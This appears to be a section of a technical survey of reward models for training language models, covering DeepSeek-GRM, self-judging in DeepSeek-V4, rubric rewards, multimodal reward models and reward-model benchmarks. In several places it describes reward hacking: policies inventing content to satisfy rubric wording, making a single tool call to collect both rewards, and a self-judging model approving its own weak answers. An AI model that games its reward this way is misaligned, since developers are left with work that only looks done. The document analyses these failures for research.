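The scalar model's RewardBench score may be wrong. The paper gives it as 81.7, but the model's scores on the four parts of the benchmark average 87.1. For another baseline, a scalar model that compares pairs of answers, the paper gives a total of 87.1, but the part scores average 81.7. The two models' totals or part scores therefore seem to have been swapped. If the scalar model's correct total is 87.1, its overall average is 70.0, about the same as DeepSeek-GRM's with one judgement. With voting, DeepSeek-GRM would still be ahead, by 1.0 point without the filter and 2.8 with it.

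The scalar model did better than DeepSeek-GRM on both parts of PPE, even when DeepSeek-GRM used 32 filtered votes. On PPE's programming questions, a single DeepSeek-GRM judgement was right 50.1% of the time, which is no better than chance, while the scalar model was right 68.8% of the time.

DeepSeek-GRM's advantage comes largely from judging harmlessness. It judged 76.1% of RMB's harmlessness pairs correctly, against 51.0% for the scalar model, but did slightly worse on the helpfulness pairs (80.5% against 83.0%). The researchers conclude that DeepSeek-GRM is less biased towards particular domains. That is a fair description of the scores, but the written judgements may not be the cause. DeepSeek-GRM had also trained on more than a million general instructions, which may have taught it when a refusal is appropriate, while the scalar model had trained only on preference data.

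When the judge received the correct answer as a reference, its score on PPE's correctness questions rose from 59.8 to 91.6. This supports Qwen3's use of references in training. Writing out reasons helps much less when the judge cannot work out the right answer itself.

### More votes or a larger model?

With random sampling, DeepSeek-GRM's overall score rose from 67.9 with one vote to 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. Filtering the votes with the meta reward model raised the last two scores to 72.0 and 72.8. These gains overstate the benefit of voting because sampling lowers the quality of a single judgement. Always choosing the most probable word scored 69.9, and 32 votes beat that by only 1.1 points without filtering and 2.9 with it.

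Most of the judge's mistakes seem to recur from one vote to the next. If each vote had an independent 68% chance of being right, the majority of 31 votes would be right about 98% of the time, far above the actual score of 71.0. More votes help when the judge overlooks something by chance, but not when it lacks the knowledge to notice a mistake.

The researchers also compared voting with using a larger judge. On RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27B model scored 88.5, and one judgement from a 671B version scored 88.4. They think this suggests that extra votes can be more effective than extra parameters.

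The comparison is uneven because the researchers trained the larger versions with fewer judgements and, for lack of resources, no reinforcement learning. Voting with the smaller model also doesn't necessarily save computation, because the 671B model uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Generating 32 equally long judgements with the 27B model would take roughly 23 times as much computation as generating one with the 671B model, though the 27B model needs much less memory.

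### Where DeepSeek-GRM falls short

The researchers describe the judge as far less efficient than a scalar model, which limits its use in large-scale reinforcement learning. Running the votes in parallel reduces the delay but not the computation. In a small sample of errors, the judge often struggled with complex answers, counting, pattern matching and questions requiring expert knowledge. Its principles were usually sound, but it sometimes gave them the wrong weights.

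Some apparent errors may be faults in the benchmark. In one case, a user complains that an assistant's cryptocurrency prices are out of date. The first answer admits the assistant has no live data and explains where to find prices. The second lists new prices, which were probably invented. DeepSeek-GRM credited the second answer with accurate prices, though it had no way to check them. It still preferred the first answer by 7 to 5, which the benchmark counts as a mistake because its label favours the second.

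These results all concern choosing between existing answers. The researchers did not train a policy with DeepSeek-GRM, leaving that to future work, so the paper does not show how well the judge resists reward hacking.

### The judge inside DeepSeek-V4

The training data for DeepSeek-V3's reward model already included reasons for the scores. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the company has the policy judge its own responses.

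V4's training starts with separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, programming and following instructions, each trained with SFT and then GRPO. More than ten of them then serve as teachers for the final model, which writes its own answers and learns to match the teachers' word probabilities. A specialist's flawed reward could therefore affect the final model, even though that model does not train on the reward directly.

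DeepSeek adapted this pipeline from V3.2, released in December 2025. It says the critical change was to replace a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks with the merging of specialists. V3.2 may therefore already have used rubrics and written judgements, but *DeepSeek-V4* does not say.

For tasks that a program cannot easily check, one network both writes and judges the answers. Suppose the task is a letter asking a landlord to fix a broken boiler:

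1. The policy writes several letters.
2. The same network receives a letter with a rubric, which might require it to describe the fault, mention earlier requests and ask for a repair date. It reasons about the letter and gives it a score.
3. GRPO uses the scores to improve the policy's letters.
4. Reinforcement learning also trains the network to judge better.

DeepSeek does not explain how it rewards the network's judgements in the last step. The human annotations presumably supply correct verdicts for some examples, much as preference labels did for DeepSeek-GRM. Without such an outside check, the network could earn a high reward by writing weak answers and approving them.

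DeepSeek claims that this arrangement gives highly robust scores and better performance with few human annotations, but it provides no measurements to support these claims in its account of the training or in its evaluation. DeepSeek gives no accuracy figure for the judge and does not compare it with a scalar reward model or a separate generative one.

The finished model performs well on open-ended tasks. It won 62.7% of comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro on everyday Chinese writing and lost 34.1%. In a blind comparison on 30 Chinese office tasks, human annotators rated it at least as good as Claude Opus 4.6 in 63% of cases. A good reward may have contributed to these results, but so may V4's new architecture, new pretraining and new way of merging specialists.

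### Should a policy judge itself?

A policy that judges its own answers needs no second set of weights, so there is no separate reward model to retrain. DeepSeek used rules to reward R1's reasoning partly to avoid this retraining. The judge changes along with the policy and can use any reasoning ability the policy gains. Judging may also be easier than writing, particularly with a rubric. For example, noticing that a letter has no repair date takes less skill than writing a persuasive letter.

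A common worry is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing over other models'. *DeepSeek-V4* reports no test for it. But the simplest form of this bias should do little harm under GRPO, because all the answers in a group come from the same policy. If the judge adds two points to each answer, the mean also rises by two and the advantages stay the same.

Mistakes that the policy and judge share are more dangerous. Suppose three of the policy's four answers give the notice period for tenants as three months, when the law requires one, and the fourth gets it right. If the judge makes the same mistake, it might score them 8, 8, 8 and 5. The wrong answers then get an advantage of 0.58 each and the right one −1.73, so training reinforces the mistake. Voting wouldn't help if the judge made the same mistake every time. A separate judge might catch it, although one from the same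 model family could easily share the error.

Another risk is that, because the weights are shared, training that makes the policy write longer answers could change how it judges length. Shan and Shao (2026) warn in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that updating the criteria and the policy together can create feedback loops and make the criteria drift. They describe this as a general risk and do not measure it in V4. It is also unclear whether V4's rubrics change during training. Fixed rubrics would keep the written criteria from drifting, but the judge's interpretation of them could still drift.

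### Exploiting a rubric

Fixed rubrics create a different problem, because a policy can learn to satisfy their wording without doing the task well. If a rubric gives credit for mentioning earlier requests, the policy may invent requests that were never made. Shan and Shao compare this to overfitting to one version of the criteria. Their framework lets a developer average the reward over several rubrics for the same prompt. DeepSeek-GRM similarly writes new principles for each vote, which should make any one set harder to exploit.

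Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, describe several defences against consistent scoring errors that their team at Huawei built into a rubric reward for questions about images. Suppose the question asks for the total on a receipt:

- **Program checks.** A language model extracts the total from the policy's answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model cannot see the correct total, so it can't copy it by mistake.
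- **Limited information.** For criteria that need judgement, a language model sees a written reference but not the image. Otherwise, it might work out the answer itself and give the policy credit for something it never wrote.
- **Essential criteria.** An answer that fails an essential criterion gets no reward. If the total has a weight of 0.5 and two minor criteria have 0.25 each, a wrong total with both minor criteria met would otherwise earn 0.5.

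Yu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with this reward on three datasets. It averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than with correctness checks alone. They chose the best checkpoint from each run by its average on these same benchmarks, so the smaller gains are uncertain. They also report that fewer bad answers received credit when they used program checks and limited information. The judge was a separate model trained before the policy, so the results support careful use of rubrics but not self-judging.

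### StepFun's check on the reasoning

StepFun tested another defence in Step 3.5 Flash. Its generative reward model reasons about a policy's answer and a fixed reference answer, then gives its confidence that the policy's answer is better. The training code converts this confidence into a win probability, which it uses in the reward, and penalises length. Answers with invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language get no reward.

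StepFun trained the judge on preference pairs and added a second model, MetaRM, to check its reasoning. If the judge chooses the right answer for a bad reason, MetaRM lowers its reward. This addresses the weakness in DeepSeek-GRM's training, where any correct ranking earned +1. DeepSeek's meta reward model works differently, since it filters finished judgements and looks only for correct rankings. (DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier is closer to StepFun's approach.)

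In a test of 200 reinforcement-learning steps on an internal model, the judge with MetaRM beat the one without it by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark. This is evidence from outside DeepSeek that the quality of a judge's reasoning matters as well as its verdict. But both judges were generative, so the test does not show that written judgements are better than scalar scores. It was also too short to show whether the policy would eventually learn to exploit the judge.

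StepFun also found a problem with detailed rubric scores. Its judge for research reports marks each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied, but the middle mark often disagreed with experts' preferences. StepFun therefore converted the three marks into two reward values, which it says gave a clearer signal and faster training. Yu and colleagues kept half marks for criteria that need judgement, so the best scale may depend on the task and the judge.

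One could test V4's approach directly by training the same specialist three times on the same prompts and annotations. The judge would be the changing policy in the first run, a frozen copy of the initial policy in the second, and a scalar reward model in the third. People would then compare answers from several points in each run. If the self-judging policy's reward kept rising while people stopped preferring its newer answers, that would be strong evidence of reward hacking. Comparing this run with the frozen-judge run would help show whether updating the judge along with the policy was responsible.

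## Reward models for images and text

When a question is about an image, a reward model has to check the answer against the picture as well as judge the writing, because an answer can be fluent and detailed but wrong about what the picture shows.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) gives an example in which Phi-4-Multimodal compared two answers about a photograph of a cat on a black laptop. The model preferred the answer that described the cat's posture and ears but called the laptop silver, and it listed the silver colour among the details the other answer had missed. When it first wrote its own description of the photograph and used that as a reference, it identified the mistake and changed its choice, so it could detect the laptop's colour but had not originally checked the answer against the photograph.

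Shanghai AI Laboratory and Skywork trained reward models that read images. The Qwen team has relied more on rules and on judges that compare answers with a reference.

### InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward

Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe a 7B scalar reward model for text, images and video in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*. They started from the laboratory's vision-language model, InternLM-XComposer2.5. In that model, a vision encoder turns an image into numerical features, a projector converts them into a form the language model can process, and the language model generates the answer.

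The researchers averaged the model's internal features over all tokens to compute the score, whereas InternLM2's reward model used only a token at the end. They froze the encoder and projector and trained the rest with the Bradley–Terry loss. Training could therefore teach the language model to use the visual features better, but it couldn't add details the encoder leaves out.

The training pairs came from public preference datasets and a new collection:

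| Input | Public pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Instructions, general questions, safety | – |
| Images | Chat, general questions | Instructions, general knowledge, documents and charts, mathematics |
| Video | – | General questions |

Most of the new pairs started as fine-tuning examples, each with a prompt and a good answer. InternLM-XComposer2.5 generated several more answers to each prompt. For general questions and documents, GPT-4o identified an answer worse than the original. For mathematics and exact instructions, a program compared the answers with the known solution.

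In the pairs that GPT-4o judged, the preferred answer always comes from the fine-tuning data and the rejected one from InternLM-XComposer2.5. The reward model may therefore have partly learned to recognise that model's writing, much as POLAR learns to recognise authorship.

### Length control and three uses

Zang and colleagues removed pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer than the rejected one. They then trained a policy with PPO and tested the effect of this filter. They also had the reward model choose the best of four answers from the trained policy:

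| Policy | Average tokens | WildVision | MIA-Bench | MM-MT-Bench | MM-Vet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | – | 37.5 | 80.4 | 3.85 | 45.8 |
| PPO, length filter | 274 | 74.6 | 84.0 | 5.70 | 54.8 |
| PPO, no length filter | 361 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 5.86 | 56.6 |
| PPO, length filter, best of four | 283 | 77.7 | 87.3 | 6.03 | 56.3 |

Without the filter, answers were 32% longer and all four scores rose. Zang and colleagues kept the filter anyway, because the models that grade these benchmarks tend to score long answers higher even when the extra detail is useless. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not ask people to compare the two policies. Choosing the best of four answers brought similar gains with only nine more tokens on average, so the reward model's scores do reflect something other than length.

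Models such as GPT-4o grade these benchmarks, and GPT-4o also labelled many of the training pairs, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-4o's preferences. On nine other benchmarks, which use multiple-choice questions or match short answers, score changes ranged from −1.7 to +3.1 points. The PPO prompts were mainly about chat and following instructions, and training apparently did little to improve how well the policy reads images.

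The researchers also used the reward model to find faulty examples in existing training data. Low-scoring examples had problems such as empty answers, invented details and questions that did not match the image or video. The researchers show some of these examples but don't report how often a low score was justified, or whether training on the cleaned data produces a better model.

### Skywork-VL Reward

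Skywork's model followed in May 2025. It starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and takes its score from the end of the answer. The training set has about 190,000 pairs, about 70% of which include images.

Most of the pairs came from three public datasets: LLaVA-Critic (labelled by GPT-4o), RLAIF-V and Skywork's own 80,000 text pairs. Wang and colleagues describe the text pairs as human-preferred, although another reward model had labelled most of them. They removed duplicates and ambiguous labels, then trained a provisional reward model on the remaining 200,000 pairs. If this model gave the preferred answer a low score, or one barely above the rejected answer's, GPT-4o wrote a new preferred answer. Like DeepSeek's filter for R1's preference pairs, this leaves fewer close comparisons. It also associates GPT-4o's style with preferred answers. Wang and colleagues don't mention checking whether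 the new answers described the image correctly.

They then added about 50,000 comparisons on mathematics and science problems, in which people judged the correctness and reasoning of the answers. Skywork's vision-language reasoning model R1V wrote 47% of these answers directly. For the others, an InternVL model described the image in words and DeepSeek-R1 solved the problem from the description. If the description is wrong, DeepSeek-R1 may reason flawlessly about a diagram that differs from the one in the image. Such answers are useful training examples if the annotators notice the mistake.

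Skywork first trained the model on image pairs only. In a second stage, it added the text pairs and cut the learning rate to a tenth of its first-stage value. It kept the vision encoder frozen throughout but trained the projector.

### Two winners on VL-RewardBench

VL-RewardBench has 1,250 questions covering general requests, hallucination (claims that the image does not support) and reasoning. The table shows accuracy on each part, on all questions together, and as an average of the three parts:

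| Model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | All questions | Average of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted as a judge | 43.4 | 42.0 | 63.0 | 48.0 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.8 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 68.8 | 64.5 |
| XComposer2.5-Reward, Shanghai's test | 84.7 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 65.8 | 70.0 |
| XComposer2.5-Reward, Skywork's test | 80.3 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
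| Skywork-VL Reward | 66.0 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 73.1 | 69.0 |

Judging from the scores, about 60% of the questions concern hallucination and only about 15% are general. Skywork's model therefore scores clearly higher across all questions, but Shanghai's model has the higher average across categories when using Shanghai's own figures. *Learning What Matters* (2026) lists almost the same scores for the two models as Skywork does.

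The scalar models' lead on general questions comes partly from their output format. According to Zang and colleagues, prompted judges often rate these pairs as ties, whereas a scalar model nearly always gives two different scores. On reasoning, both scalar models did worse than GPT-4o. Despite its 50,000 reasoning comparisons, Skywork's model scored two points below the model it was built from, a difference of only about six questions.

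Neither team reports checking its training pairs for overlap with VL-RewardBench. This would have been useful, since overlap with RewardBench had affected Skywork's first text dataset.

Neither of the two worked examples in Skywork's paper contains a visual mistake. In one, two answers correctly find the area of a sector, but one scores 5.86 and the other scores −15.5 because it keeps repeating "wait". In the other, a correct reading of a bar chart scores −10.36 because it lists the numbers twice. A policy trained on such scores would become more concise, but it might also stop rechecking its work. R1-Zero rechecked its work more as its accuracy rose.

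### Learned scores beside correctness checks

Skywork used its reward model to create preference pairs for the base model of R1V2, the second version of its reasoning model, and trained the base model on them with mixed preference optimisation (MPO), which combines several preference signals. The score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, rose from 69.2 to 73.5. Pairs chosen by Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, which had not been trained as judges, raised it to 71.2 and 71.8 respectively, about half of the gain.

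This test used one benchmark and did not compare the reward model with a rule-based reward. *BaseReward* (2025) makes this comparison for another scalar reward model based on Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers trained policies on questions with known answers, using a right-or-wrong rule, the learned score, or a hybrid that first checks for an exact match. The hybrid improved results most consistently. This supports using a learned score alongside a correctness check, as Qwen2.5-Math did for text.

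A rule-based reward can also be enough for a large gain. *MM-Eureka* (2025) applies DeepSeek-R1's method to Qwen2.5-VL models with 7B and 32B parameters. A right answer earns 1 and the correct format earns 0.5. A right answer in the wrong format therefore earns more than a wrong answer in the right format, whereas the two earn the same under R1-Zero's equal weights.

### VisualPRM and the steps of a visual solution

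Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, trained an 8B process reward model to find incorrect steps, such as a misread diagram at the start of a solution whose later reasoning is sound. They used InternVL2.5 models to generate about 400,000 solutions with two million steps in total. They then sampled 16 continuations from each step and, like Qwen's team, counted a step as wrong only if all 16 failed.

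This rule is very lenient on multiple-choice questions. If a step misreads the image and all 16 continuations end in a random guess among four options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or 99%, so the step would almost always count as correct. Only about 10% of the training steps count as wrong, compared with 29% in the researchers' human-labelled test set, although other models wrote most of the solutions in that set. But a stricter threshold made the reward model worse, as it had for Qwen.

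VisualPRM scores each step and averages the results. The table shows average scores on seven reasoning benchmarks when it chooses among eight solutions:

| Policy | One solution | VisualPRM's choice of eight |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V2.6 8B | 29.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 41.4 | 45.1 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 32.8 | 41.2 |
| InternVL2.5 78B | 46.0 | 51.9 |

For the InternVL2.5 8B policy, this was 1.5 points better than a reward model that scored whole solutions and was trained on nearly the same data. The lead grew to 4.3 points with 128 solutions to choose from. With more candidates, the reward model is also more likely to overrate one, and averaging over steps may limit the effect of a single overrated passage. Qwen's text models had shown no such advantage for step scores at 72B.

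The test set, VisualProcessBench, has 2,866 solutions with 26,950 labelled steps, and a model has to find every wrong step. The score is the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong steps, so a model can't score well by approving everything. VisualPRM scored 62.0, GPT-4o 60.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 62.3. Random guessing gives 50, so none of them is a dependable critic. The labels may also contain errors. Thirteen people produced them in three days, or about 40 seconds per step if they worked eight-hour days, though they had the correct answers and could skip questions.

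### Rewards in Qwen3-VL

*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) divides reinforcement learning into a reasoning stage and a general stage. The reasoning stage uses about 30,000 text and image queries whose answers a program can check, including mathematics, visual puzzles and grounding (locating an object in an image).

Programs can score locations by degree. Wu mentions a common measure, intersection over union:

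IoU = area where the two boxes overlap / area that they cover together

If the reference box is 100 by 100 pixels, and the policy's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 8,000 pixels and the combined area is 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67.

The general stage covers tasks such as captioning, document parsing and reading clocks. Rules check whether answers follow formats and exact instructions. For more open-ended tasks, Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct or the text model Qwen3 scores the answer against a reference. Qwen3 doesn't receive the image, so the reference has to contain every visual fact that matters. If a reference caption omits a dog in the background, Qwen3 can't determine whether an answer that mentions the dog is correct.

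For Qwen3, the team had also used a scalar reward model, trained on human preferences, for tasks without a reference answer. The Qwen3-VL report describes no such model, though it lists helpfulness and style among the aims of training.

Some tasks are designed to discourage answers based on habit. In counter-intuitive counting, for example, the policy might be given a drawing of a dog with five legs, and it would receive no reward for the usual answer, four.

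Qwen3-VL can also use tools to examine an image over several turns. Qwen3-32B judges the final answer, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B judges whether the policy interpreted the tools' output correctly. In early experiments, policies learned to make only one tool call, however hard the task, and still earn both rewards. The team therefore added a reward for making about as many calls as Qwen2.5-VL-72B estimated the task would need. This discourages the shortcut, but a policy could still make pointless calls to reach the target. The team's description of the training gives no figures for the added reward's effect.

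### Written reasoning about images

R1-Reward, another Chinese multimodal reward model, writes out its reasoning before it judges. It came second to the scalar BaseReward model in the tests in *BaseReward*. This suggests that a scalar model can perform as well as a reasoning judge, although the researchers were testing their own model. *VRPRM* (2025), by contrast, questions whether a reward model that doesn't reason can reliably guide a policy that does. It adds written reasoning to step scoring and trains the judge by reinforcement learning.

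The order of the reasoning steps may matter more than whether the model reasons at all. Phi-4-Multimodal gave reasons for choosing the silver laptop, but it got the answer right only when it described the photograph first. *MJ1* (2026) trains a judge to follow this order. The judge describes each image while there is still little text to draw attention away from it, lists the claims in each answer, checks them against its descriptions and then gives a score. Training also rewards the judge for reaching the same verdict when the images swap positions.

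Accuracy still has much room for improvement. *MJ1* reports that on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a broad test from 2025, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro score 70% to 76%, while the best open models score about 64%.

### Does text ability suffer?

Both teams also tested their models on the text-only RewardBench. The table compares each with an earlier text reward model from the same developer:

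| Part | InternLM2 7B | XComposer2.5-Reward | Skywork Llama 3.1 8B v0.2 | Skywork-VL Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.2 | 90.8 | 94.7 | 90.0 |
| Chat Hard | 69.5 | 83.8 | 88.4 | 87.5 |
| Safety | 87.2 | 87.8 | 92.7 | 91.1 |
| Reasoning | 94.5 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 91.8 |
| Average | 87.6 | 88.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 |

(Zang and colleagues give their model's average as 88.6, but its four parts average 88.1.)

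Both multimodal models are weaker than their text-only counterparts on ordinary chat and reasoning. Shanghai's model makes up for this with a higher Chat Hard score, while Skywork's loses three points overall. On RM-Bench, Shanghai's model scored 55.9 in mathematics, compared with 71.4 for InternLM2's 7B reward model. Adding images may not be the cause, because the preference data also changed and Skywork switched its base model from Llama to Qwen. Training the same base model on the same text pairs, with and without image pairs, would show how adding images affects text scores.

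VisualPRM also helped on text-only problems. When it chose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-7B, the MATH-500 score rose from 75.5 to 81.6 and the score on GPQA's science questions rose from 36.4 to 41.4. Wang and colleagues do not compare it with a process reward model trained only on text.

### Does the reward depend on the image?

A policy can earn reward on image questions without using the image. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) introduces a way to check for this before training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers each question 16 times with the image and 16 times without it. The share of right answers with the image (b) minus the share without it (q) estimates how much the image helps.

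Guessing can produce a strong but useless training signal. If p is the chance of a right answer, a group of five answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability

1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵

If the model guesses blindly among four options, p is 0.25 and the result is 0.76, so GRPO would reinforce lucky guesses in about three-quarters of the groups. The researchers built a training set on which the model was right only 0.3% of the time without the image.

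Other teams have taken simpler precautions. When preparing Qwen3-VL's long-reasoning examples for SFT, the Qwen team dropped mathematics problems that a text model could solve without the image. Yu and colleagues rewrote many multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones, which cut the multiple-choice share of one training set from 48% to 13%.

A policy can mention objects in an image without understanding it. Under the judge's instructions in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a stock refusal is ungrounded if it adds only that the image contains knives, but a refusal can count as grounded if it explains that the image shows how to make a weapon. A program that searched for object names would accept both.

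Skywork-VL Reward may have scored 80.0 on hallucination because it compares answers with the image, or because it learned to mark down detailed descriptions. Its base model scored 42.0, below chance, as one would expect from a judge that favours detail, so reversing that preference could raise the score considerably. The reward models also need to be tested with the image removed or replaced by another, but neither Skywork nor Zang and colleagues report such results. If the score stayed near 80 without the right image, the model would be judging the text alone.

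## What reward-model tests measure, in English and in Chinese

Text reward models can also score well on a test without being good at training a policy. The direct way to check is to train a policy with each reward model and have people compare the results, but this costs far more than scoring existing answers. Developers therefore rely on public test sets, though their models rank very differently from one set to another.

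### Three common test sets

RewardBench has 2,985 prompts in four parts (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning). Each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. *S2J* (2025) explains that the rejected answer often has a subtle but verifiable flaw, such as a factual error or a bug.

RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness. Depending on the format, the reward model either chooses between two answers or picks the best of several. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still uses RMB.

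*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced PPE. Its preference half has 16,038 votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users on answers from 20 chat models. The correctness half has 2,555 prompts that test mathematics, science, programming, general knowledge and following exact instructions. Each prompt has 32 answers and a check that shows which are right. All 32 come from the same model, so a reward model cannot succeed by recognising a stronger model's style. Reinforcement learning is similar, because all the answers to a prompt come from one policy.

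Length can be a shortcut even in the correctness half. A baseline that judges only by length was right on 31% of the programming pairs, presumably because it chose the longer program. If so, always choosing the shorter one would be right on about 69%. InternLM2's 20B reward model was right on 58%, Skywork's first 27B model on 59% and InternLM2's 7B model on 44%, which is worse than chance.

### The same models on different tests

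*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* collects published scores for nine models. The first four are trained reward models, and the others are general chat models prompted to act as judges:

| Model | RewardBench | PPE, preferences | PPE, correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 2 27B | 94.1 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 60.2 |
| Nemotron-4 340B Reward | 92.0 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 69.9 |
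| ArmoRM 8B | 90.4 | 60.6 | 61.2 | 64.6 |
| InternLM2 20B | 90.2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.8 | 66.1 | 59.8 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 65.3 | 58.8 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.1 | 65.3 | 59.2 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 81.5 | 62.8 | 58.5 | 65.7 |

The models that score higher on RewardBench tend to score lower on PPE's human preferences. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.69, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. On PPE's correctness questions, the four trained reward models rank in exactly the reverse of their RewardBench order.

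The paper gives Skywork's model 56.6 on both halves of PPE, but the preference score is doubtful. The correctness score agrees with Frick and colleagues' results, but Liu and colleagues later reported a preference score of 63.6 for a 27B model from the same series. If 63.6 is right, Skywork's model would beat the other three trained reward models on human preferences, and the correlation would weaken to −0.46. The correctness scores would still show that Skywork's lead on RewardBench does not carry over to other tests.

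A score can also depend on which parts of a test are counted. Nemotron-4 340B scores 69.9 on RMB in this table but 59.8 in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*. The Qwen team averaged RMB's two formats, choosing between two answers and finding the best of several. The two-answer questions alone average 69.8, so the higher figure probably leaves out the second format, which is harder.

### Qwen's comparison

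The Qwen team tested its 72B reward model for Qwen2.5 against three others:

| Test | Nemotron-4 340B | Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | Athene-RM 70B | Qwen2.5-RM 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.0 | 94.1 | 88.3 | 91.6 |
| RMB | 59.8 | 64.6 | 74.0 | 68.7 |
| PPE, preferences | 59.3 | 64.3 | 66.5 | 64.8 |
| PPE, correctness | 60.6 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 69.9 |
| Qwen's Chinese preferences | 50.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 61.3 |

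Athene-RM comes last on RewardBench but first on RMB and on the human-preference half of PPE. Frick led the work on both Athene-RM and PPE, so both may reflect the same assumptions about what people prefer. The Qwen team's model leads only on the correctness half of PPE, although the team writes that it leads on PPE.

The team warns that tuning a reward model for one benchmark can make it worse on others and may harm the policy trained with it. It also reports that, in repeated experiments, a higher benchmark score didn't necessarily lead to a better policy. The report does not include those experiments, so readers cannot tell how weak the link was or which reward models the team compared.

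### When a better score leads to a better policy

Frick and colleagues trained the same base model with several reward models and put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, where users voted on their answers. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

The Allen Institute for AI, which created RewardBench, ran larger experiments for the second version. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In most parts of the test, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four. Scores are about 20 points lower than on the first version, partly because of this format. A model that prefers the right answer to any single wrong one 90% of the time would rank it above all three only about 73% of the time, if its errors were independent.

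A separate part of the test covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score red and green above brown, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between red and green. If it scored red well above green, a policy trained with it could learn to answer "red" every time.

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers from one fixed policy, using questions from seven benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) also reports that reward models that score higher on its test choose better solutions in programming and mathematics.

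The RewardBench 2 paper then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. The starting policy, Tulu 3 8B, averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version.

Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, which may understate the differences between reward models. If a policy improves at first and then starts exploiting its reward model, the best checkpoint comes from before its performance declines.

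Some reward models with high scores hardly improved the policy. This happened mainly when the reward model and the policy started from different models, for example when a reward model built on Llama's chat model was used to train Tulu, which has the same pretrained base but different fine-tuning. Results also fell sharply when a reward model trained only on Skywork's preference data scored answers to Tulu's prompts. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the method behind a top reward model instead of using the finished model, which conflicts with Skywork's aim of providing reward models for other developers to download.

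A reward model can still improve a policy built on a different starting model. Skywork's older 27B reward model, built on Gemma, improved a Qwen policy, and POLAR, built on InternLM, improved both Llama and Qwen policies. Some of these gains were largest on chat benchmarks, where a mismatch may do less harm than on the mix of skills that Malik and colleagues tested.

It is easier to predict how well a reward model will choose answers than how well it will work in training. This is partly because a fixed policy gives the reward model ordinary answers, while a policy in training can move towards answers the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues found signs of overrating even without training, as many reward models chose worse programs when they had more candidates to choose from.

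Accuracy also ignores the size of the score differences. Malik and colleagues cite research showing that the spread of a reward model's scores affects training too. Suppose two reward models always put the better of two answers first, one by 0.01 and the other by 0.2. With a drift penalty of β = 0.05, as in the PPO experiments, the best policy under the first model multiplies the odds of the better answer by e^(0.01/0.05), or 1.2. Under the second model, it multiplies them by e^(0.2/0.05), or about 55. Both models have an accuracy of 100%. (GRPO's rescaling of rewards removes most of this difference.)

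POLAR's pretraining is another example, since it led to a better policy without making the 7B reward model more accurate. Test scores therefore help reject poor reward models and predict how well a reward model will choose among finished answers, but they do little to predict which of two good reward models will train the better policy.

### A Chinese test with human labels

These test sets are mostly in English. PPE's preference half includes 1,823 Chinese pairs, about 11% of the total. On Qwen's in-house Chinese test, even the best models score low, and Nemotron-4 340B scores at chance. Qwen's own model leads Athene-RM by only 0.2 points. The Qwen team has not published the test, so nobody else can check whether the reward models misjudge Chinese or the labels are unusually noisy.

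Wen, Lou and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu built a public alternative, CheemsBench (*Cheems*, 2025). It has 1,146 Chinese prompts from public datasets and 1,346 instructions from real users, each with five answers from models such as Qwen2, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.

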